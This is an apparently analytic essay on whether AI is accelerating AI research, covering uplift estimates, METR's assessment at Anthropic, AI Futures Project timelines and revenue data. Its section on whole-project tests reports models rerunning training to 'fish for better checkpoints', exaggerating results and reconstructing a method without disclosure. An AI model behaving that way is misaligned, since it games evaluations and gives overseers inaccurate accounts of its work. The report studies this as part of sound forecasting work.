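| Present uplift | Basis | AC if uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Follow-up trial, new programmers | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | Follow-up trial, returning programmers | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 | November 2027 |
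| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 | May 2027 |

With a five-month doubling time, disagreement about present uplift alone changes the predicted date of AC by up to about two and a half years. Assuming a present uplift of 4 instead of 2 brings AC forward by eight months, while assuming 1.04 delays it by almost two years. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays AC by only three and a half months.

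The extreme estimates are less plausible than the middle ones. The trial's figures describe late 2025, so uplift should have grown by August 2026. If 1.04 was correct in December 2025, AC would arrive around September 2029 instead of spring 2030. The survey's figure of 4 was also a few months old by August, and dating it to April moves its forecast to May 2027. The two forecasts would still be more than two years apart. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in uplift, because Anthropic's staff have better models and more computing power than open-source volunteers. An uplift near 1.04 is hard to believe for Anthropic, because METR estimated in November that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

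Better measurements of uplift could distinguish a slow setting from a fast one before AC. Suppose uplift is 2 in August 2026 in both settings, and uplift minus one doubles every 5 months in the slow setting and every 3.5 months in the fast one. The predicted uplifts differ by a factor of 1.5 after eight or nine months, around May 2027, half a year before the fast setting reaches AC. But the estimates of 1.2 and 4 differ by a factor of more than 3. If the measurement error is that large, the settings can't be distinguished until March 2028, after the fast one has reached AC.

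The forecasters' own median dates for AC were about as far apart as the dates in the table. In August, adjusted for what the model omits, they were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is only limited evidence, because he chose the parameters for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

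### From more code to faster progress

Output might seem a more objective measure than staff opinion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into shared projects as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies for research. He assumed that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version, research output is

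Y = C^0.5 · N^0.5

where C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work. An eightfold rise in code then means each hour of coding produces perhaps 23 times as much as before, and uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all day coding, each hour produces only about four times as much, and uplift is 3.07.

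The value of the additional code matters more. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing by the central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to about 2.

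Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that coding activity among programmers more broadly had risen far more than software releases. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush argues that adjusting for both longer code and low-value code could reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

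Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The total could be higher because AI also helps with other tasks. If it makes those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.8 becomes 3.2.

Even a correct figure for uplift overstates the pace of progress. Kwa allows for the computing power that experiments need by using Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed rises with uplift to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms and chips again supply equal shares of the growth in effective compute, the overall pace is 1.39 times what it would be without AI. The table below shows these steps for each estimate.

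| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold code, all as useful as before | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.39 |
| Longer code, and less help with high-stakes code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.20–1.25 |
| Rush's 2.5-fold increase in useful code | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Anthropic staff survey, taken at face value | 4 | 2.14 | 1.57 |

The highest estimate of uplift is 2.5 times the lowest, but the resulting paces of progress differ by a factor of less than 1.4. That is below the threshold of 1.5 for a visible difference, so no one could tell from the pace alone which estimate is right.

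The estimates are for spring 2026, when Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace. They are all below METR's estimate for the autumn. By the same arithmetic, AI labour alone would need an uplift of about 7 to double the pace, and reaching that uplift would have required rapid growth over the summer.

### Giving AI a whole research project

Uplift depends on both AI and the people who use it. Evaluators can find out which parts of research AI can do alone by giving it a complete project without human help. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and tests in 2026 have supported that expectation.

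In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, having spent months on the same questions, could grade the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, discarded them after small or badly designed tests, and settled on weak negative results. AI reviewers identified many of the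 same faults, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

A second attempt at one paper, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, except that this agent used up its budget in just over two days. Because the same failures occurred with a different model and different software, a poor set-up is less likely to have caused them.

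The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The reviewers' criticisms are specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, but two papers are too few to estimate how often AI would fail on other questions.

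Epoch AI used a measurable goal instead of a reviewer's judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans that neither model had encountered. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The model also appeared to have copied earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated training runs with almost no changes to benefit from random variation, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and their write-ups exaggerated the results. People would therefore have to check such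 work carefully, which reduces the time AI saves.

Fable 5's score may understate what Anthropic can do internally because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, the company deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. Implementing a known method was still difficult. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither fully matched its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing SDPO without disclosing it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up.

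The companies' own accounts suggest more progress than the outside tests do. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work with Claude. These accounts are compatible with the outside tests if the decisions people still make are the important ones. A count of decisions gives choosing a research question the same weight as choosing which file to edit next.

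### What a failed project shows about the automation fraction

A rejected paper shows that AI can't yet do every task in a project, so the automation fraction f is below 100%, but it gives little idea how far below. If engineering makes up half of the labour and AI can do all of it, labour can speed up by at most a factor of 1/(1−f) = 2. If engineering makes up 90%, the limit is 10. AI working alone would fail in both cases because nobody supplies the missing judgement, but a human researcher working with it could be five times as productive in the second case as in the first.

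Results from tests of whole projects may therefore change little through much of a takeoff, then improve suddenly when AI learns the last necessary skills. By contrast, AI can score highly on every test of separate engineering tasks while people still do the work that limits progress. A forecaster who relied only on whole-project tests would tend to expect a slower takeoff than one who relied only on separate-task tests, even if both were studying the same AI.

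Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much frontier AI development needs open-ended research of the kind they tested. A company might make rapid progress through many small improvements on measurable goals, which AI already does well. The tests are also hard to reuse, because later models may learn a published paper's contents in training. Evaluators therefore need a new question each time, and a higher score may only mean that the new question was easier. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have done, but establishing a reliable trend would require many such projects.

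Newer models haven't closed the gap on ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This result also doesn't show how much faster the staff could work with the models' help.

A more direct way to measure the automation fraction is to list the tasks in AI research and judge each one separately. Epoch AI has published a first list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. The ratings are judgements, and a simple average would treat all tasks as equally important. Converting them into an automation fraction requires data on how much time researchers spend on each task, both with and without AI. The same data would help to check Kwa's estimate, which assumes that coding took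 half of researchers' time before AI.

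## Measurements of the pace of progress inside AI companies

A company's own records can show whether its models are improving faster, even if nobody knows how much AI helped with each task. These records include test scores for unreleased models and the dates staff began using them. METR examined such records at Anthropic in 2026, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier within a week of the results.

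### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says some information must stay private because it could help malicious actors or competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it.

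METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose when a finding depended on redacted evidence, and it said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for a future model and details of what limits Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

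METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

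Anthropic's interests are harder to judge. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A high figure for the pace of progress might have impressed investors and supported his call, but a figure below two kept the company under a threshold in its safety policy.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

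| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising | Depends on evidence that readers can't check |
| AECI trend since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The interval covers only errors in each model's score |
| AECI trend under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Most of the choices fit the data about equally well |
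| Trend with all developers' models included | 1.4 | Other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks |

The range in the third row is wide because the index depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Analysts estimate the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together, from a record of which models solved which tasks. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so they have to assume how far apart the tasks are. If the hardest tasks are further apart than assumed, the index understates the improvement of a new model that solves a few more of them, and if they are closer together, it overstates the improvement.

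The benchmarks are also running out of hard tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that METR has the same trouble with public models, whose research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

METR gives two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with their models a weaker measure of Anthropic's pace. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the recent increase look larger, even if every score were correct.

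A single large jump can look like a faster trend too. Suppose an index rises at a steady 15 points a year, except that one model halfway through the year adds an extra 4 points. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 21 points a year, or 1.4 times the true rate.

Mowshowitz reports that adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models are evidence against a single jump at Mythos, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster trend. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the internal scores provide fewer independent measurements than their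 number suggests.

A factor of 1.63 is still a large acceleration. A forecast depends on how much of the change is a one-time jump and how much is a steeper slope, because only the steeper slope keeps adding to capability.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though this share is a guess. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, and its staff had no consensus on it.

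The interviews that METR could describe gave mixed evidence on AI's role in speeding up research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Staff also described early signs that AI might soon make important contributions to model training on its own, though it couldn't yet do so in the most important parts.

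In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji that their colleagues could see, and staff at any company may misjudge their own speed.

The polls are still compatible with METR's estimate. Kwa's conversion from uplift to pace gives a pace of 2.5 for an uplift of 12. If staff exaggerated by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, their true uplift was 8 and the pace would be 2.1. Both results would be lower if the conversion accounted for new ideas becoming harder to find.

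Changes in training methods may explain the rest. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up earlier, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies were also expanding reinforcement learning then and letting models use more computation for each answer. METR's baseline already includes much of that period, so the arrival of reasoning models can't alone explain a later doubling. Further expansion of the same methods could have contributed.

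One of Epoch's four measures, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on these conditions. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks companies train for. METR's result is similarly limited to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers.

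Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably also drove some of the acceleration. METR ruled out the computation used to make a model, but researchers use other chips to test ideas beforehand. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times as much computing power for experiments makes research twice as fast with no help from AI. With algorithms supplying half of all progress, the overall pace would then be 1.5 times as fast. Published data can't show how much of this happened at Anthropic.

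Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. The check might have helped show whether capabilities research had received an unusual increase in chips.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

A doubling in the pace of progress matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. According to Cotra, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

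In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

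No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) raised a related objection in the spring. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automated research, but did not think Anthropic's February report had established this. METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

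By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already had. Whether it had depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. According to dprkay, the recent trend is 29 AECI points a year, which makes the earlier trend about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times that rate.

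### How the AI Futures Project got from two to 1.7

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI itself speeds up progress, so the project's forecasters needed to remove the other causes from METR's figure. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the pace doubled and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress 1.7-fold.

Speed-ups from separate causes multiply, so a cause responsible for 80% of a doubling accounts for a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, leaving a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, for everything else. Simple addition gives almost the same number, 1.8, because 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 is 0.8. If the total speed-up is the benchmark figure of 1.9 instead of 2, both methods give about 1.7.

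The uncertainty in METR's two inputs matters more than the choice of method, as the following calculation shows.

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

METR wouldn't be surprised by any of the paces in the first column. Near the top of the table, AI's contribution is about what forecasters had expected for 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to Mowshowitz. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

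### From 1.7 to February 2027

The forecasters turned this figure into a date by discarding the simulated paths that didn't match it. Across the remaining paths, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027.

Few of the original paths pass this filter, and those that do are unusual. On the median path that passes, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In the model's original version, AI at that level raises a company's average taste by only 12%, but the gain grows quickly as AI overtakes better researchers. The paths that pass are therefore close to the point where gains speed up, and many of them reach SAR within three months.

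The February 2027 date therefore depends on the reason for the speed-up. The filter selects paths with unusually good research taste because such paths can produce a 1.7-fold speed-up in this model. If the real speed-up came mainly from coding, AI's taste may still be well below that of a median researcher, and much more work would remain before SAR. AI agents' poor results on open-ended research projects are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

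A second condition, that the speed-up was 1.2 in May, makes the forecast later, because most paths that reach 1.7 in November were lower in May and grew faster over the summer. In an invented example, the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. If it rises from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubles every 3.3 months and the speed-up reaches about 3.5 by May 2027. If it starts from 0.1, it doubles every 2.1 months and the speed-up reaches 5.9 by then. The May value of 1.2 is close to the estimates of 1.20 to 1.25 that follow from Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code in the spring.

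Filtering on a speed-up of 1.7 gives the new measurement more weight than its uncertainty warrants if the August forecast still had any value. If that forecast was centred on 1.2 and was about as uncertain as METR's figure, for example, combining the two would give a speed-up of about 1.4. The forecasters had a reason not to combine them, since they had come to think that their model was wrong, but that is also a reason to doubt the model's predictions for the period after November.

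### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that rely on fewer parts of the model. All but one of their central dates for SAR fall in 2027.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters |
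| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Whether staff judge their own speed correctly |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 | The shape of the curve |
| Extend the growth in how much research speed-up each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 | Whether AI already helped noticeably a year ago |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Sometime in 2027 | Whether software improvements alone can sustain acceleration |
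| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 | How good AI's research taste already is |

The straight-line method assumes that AI won't speed up research any further, but it still gives a date before the end of 2027 because the recent pace is already so far above the old one. A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate can therefore expect SAR soon without believing in runaway acceleration, if the project is right about how much AI's taste has to improve.

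Extrapolations of automation levels can depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR's simpler model uses, drawn through the same figures, reaches 99% around April 2027. Even 100% on this measure would fall short of SAR if people still had to supply high-level supervision. Mowshowitz cites a similar extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of the work could be automated by the end of the year.

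Agreement among the methods adds less support than their number suggests, because most of them use the same data from one company.

Overall, the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

### Why the August forecast was too low

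The forecasters considered whether different parameter values or changes to the model's structure could explain the project's error, but they have not yet reached a strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding just before AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone.

In August, Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and expected uplift minus one to double every five months, which implies an uplift of about 2.5 in November. Kwa's conversion gives a pace of only 1.33 for that uplift, even on the generous assumption that AI speeds up all research work as much as coding. Reaching 1.7 would require an uplift of almost 5, nearly twice as much. But an uplift of 2.5 would be enough if research sped up almost in proportion to it, with hardly any delay from waiting for experiments.

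If uplift was higher than Kokotajlo thought, a shortage of chips could still hold research back later. If a modest uplift produced the whole effect, scarce computing power is a weaker obstacle than in most models, and further gains in AI labour would be worth more. An accurate measurement of uplift at Anthropic could help to choose between these explanations, but the Slack polls are too crude for that.

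### Google DeepMind and the role of computing power

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

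Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. New ideas become harder to find as software improves, so a company has to keep increasing its research effort to hold a steady pace. If AI supplies part of that increase, it contributes a great deal to progress without visibly speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models than those covered by the October figures.

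The contrast with Anthropic is harder to interpret. Google may have delegated less of its research to AI, or its earlier progress may have been faster, which would make the same recent pace look like less of an acceleration. The companies use different indices and haven't published enough to put them on one scale. The 88% figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because one counts code changes and the other counts research and development work. Google's result does show that acceleration at one leading company isn't yet evidence of acceleration across the industry.

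On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

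This supports METR's conclusion about training computation, although "most" allows for an exception such as Mythos. It also lowers the uplift needed to double the overall pace of progress. Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the pace if they supply half of the growth in effective compute, but only 2.25 times as fast if they supply 80%. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, the required uplift falls from 9 to about 5. These figures don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

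Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers can need many chips even if their training runs are small, provided they spend most of their computing power on experiments. His remarks are therefore as consistent with Tadepalli's objection as with METR's conclusion.

### Progress against the AI 2027 scenario

Progress can also be compared with the AI 2027 scenario, which made dated predictions for a fast takeoff. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

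In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, the forecasters expected slower growth in training computation and staff to delay it further.

By November, the world had moved ahead of the scenario on one measure, AI's effect on research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts the world five months ahead. The grading covers a mixture of measured outcomes, and its pace of 75%, if held since the scenario's publication in April 2025, would have left the world almost four months behind by July. AI may have begun to speed up research at a lower level of capability than the scenario assumed.

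Naam also compares the scenario with work inside companies, and the result is far less favourable. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in the original scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. If these comparisons are sound, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while it still failed at most long, messy tasks. That is possible when people supply the judgement and AI does the many short tasks between their decisions. It would also mean the remaining tasks are harder to automate than benchmark trends imply.

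### Evidence about the period before full automation

METR's assessment raises the estimated speed of AI research during the stage when people still take part in it, and moves the likely date of full automation earlier. It is only indirect evidence about whether progress accelerates or fizzles out after that.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless gives a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that this treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect superintelligence to be far off usually dispute that step. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may take a long time to collect however quickly AI research moves. He argues that METR's assessment should not change their minds about this, because METR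 measured only progress towards automating AI research.

Evidence about bottlenecks within AI research would be more relevant. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Seeing no bottleneck today would also prove little about later stages. Cotra estimates Anthropic's uplift at about ten. By Forethought's formula, ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast with a mild bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) and 3.2 times as fast without one (ρ = 0). These speeds are too close to tell apart, and they differ clearly only when labour has grown far more.

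## Investment, revenue, jobs and economic output

The best evidence on the pace of progress inside AI companies is private, but most economic data are public. AI affects some economic measures years before others, so the point at which slow and fast takeoff models begin to predict different values depends on the measure.

As in GATE, investment can move first because it depends only on what investors expect. An AI company's revenue can follow quickly, since a few thousand large customers are enough to multiply it. Employment takes longer to change because employers have to reorganise work before they can do it with fewer people, and many workers who lose one job find another.

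Total output will be the last of these measures to show AI's effect, because AI is still a tiny part of it. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be about a quarter of 1% of world output, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would take two more years to reach about 2% of world output.

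### Investment and the price of computing power

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company expects $451.6 billion of this to come due by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year. That is a third more than its current annualized revenue of $81 billion, so modest growth would cover it.

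These commitments therefore fit slow settings as well as fast ones. They are tiny compared with the quarter of world output that GATE's planner invests in AI. Half of the total falls due after 2030, and in the fastest forecasts AI does all cognitive work by then. The late due dates could suggest that buyers doubt those forecasts, but suppliers may also insist on long contracts.

The rental price of chips may be more informative. Todd argues that as AI improves, the price of an hour of computing should approach the value of the work AI can do in that hour. In spring 2026, an H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour, and he estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote worker, the price might rise towards $50 an hour, a typical white-collar wage in the United States.

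The price of computing normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had risen by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. A temporary chip shortage could also cause such a rise. A price that kept rising while chip supply grew quickly would be better evidence of a fast setting.

### Dating the Automated Coder from revenue

The AI Futures Project has three methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, one of which uses revenue. Its forecasters fit an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters then guess the leading company's annual revenue when it reaches AC and use the curve to convert that figure into an ECI score. Their model calculates when AI will reach that score. Because this method ties revenue to capability rather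 than directly to time, the forecast can allow for slower growth in data centres or faster research.

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the rule implies that revenue grows 8.6-fold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold.

The next table shows how much the date depends on the guess about revenue at AC. The three revenue levels are invented, and the calculation starts from $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

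| Annual revenue at AC | Revenue grows 3-fold a year | 5-fold | 8.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | January 2028 | August 2027 | June 2027 |
| $1 trillion | February 2029 | May 2028 | December 2027 |
| $10 trillion | March 2031 | October 2029 | January 2029 |

Nobody has a good way to choose between the rows. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an earlier post from the project, extrapolated frontier AI revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but said it was unclear how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

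Revenue also depends on things other than capability. The forecasters note that their curve leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. The second omission could matter most just before AC. A company that expects its AI to speed up research has a reason to move chips from customers to its researchers, so its revenue could level off as its progress accelerates.

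### Revenue growth in 2026

Anthropic's run rate, which scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May. The run rate rose from $4 billion to $81 billion in 15 months, growing about elevenfold a year.

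Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* warns that a run rate can exaggerate growth if the recent period was unusually strong, but Anthropic's accounts support its run rate. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67 billion, close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter. Profit is a poorer guide. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, although Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter.

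The quarterly accounts also show a sharp slowdown in revenue growth. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Since third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, Anthropic must have earned about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore grew 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second and 1.45-fold from the second to the third, which is equivalent to 4.4-fold growth a year. Anthropic expects growth to slow from its historical pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026).

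In the spring, Todd had proposed Anthropic's revenue as an indicator of acceleration. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counted, which did not include Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that increase came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic, after catching up with OpenAI, would slow to OpenAI's pace or keep its own, which would mean an acceleration for AI as a whole. The third-quarter figure of 4.4 is much closer to OpenAI's pace.

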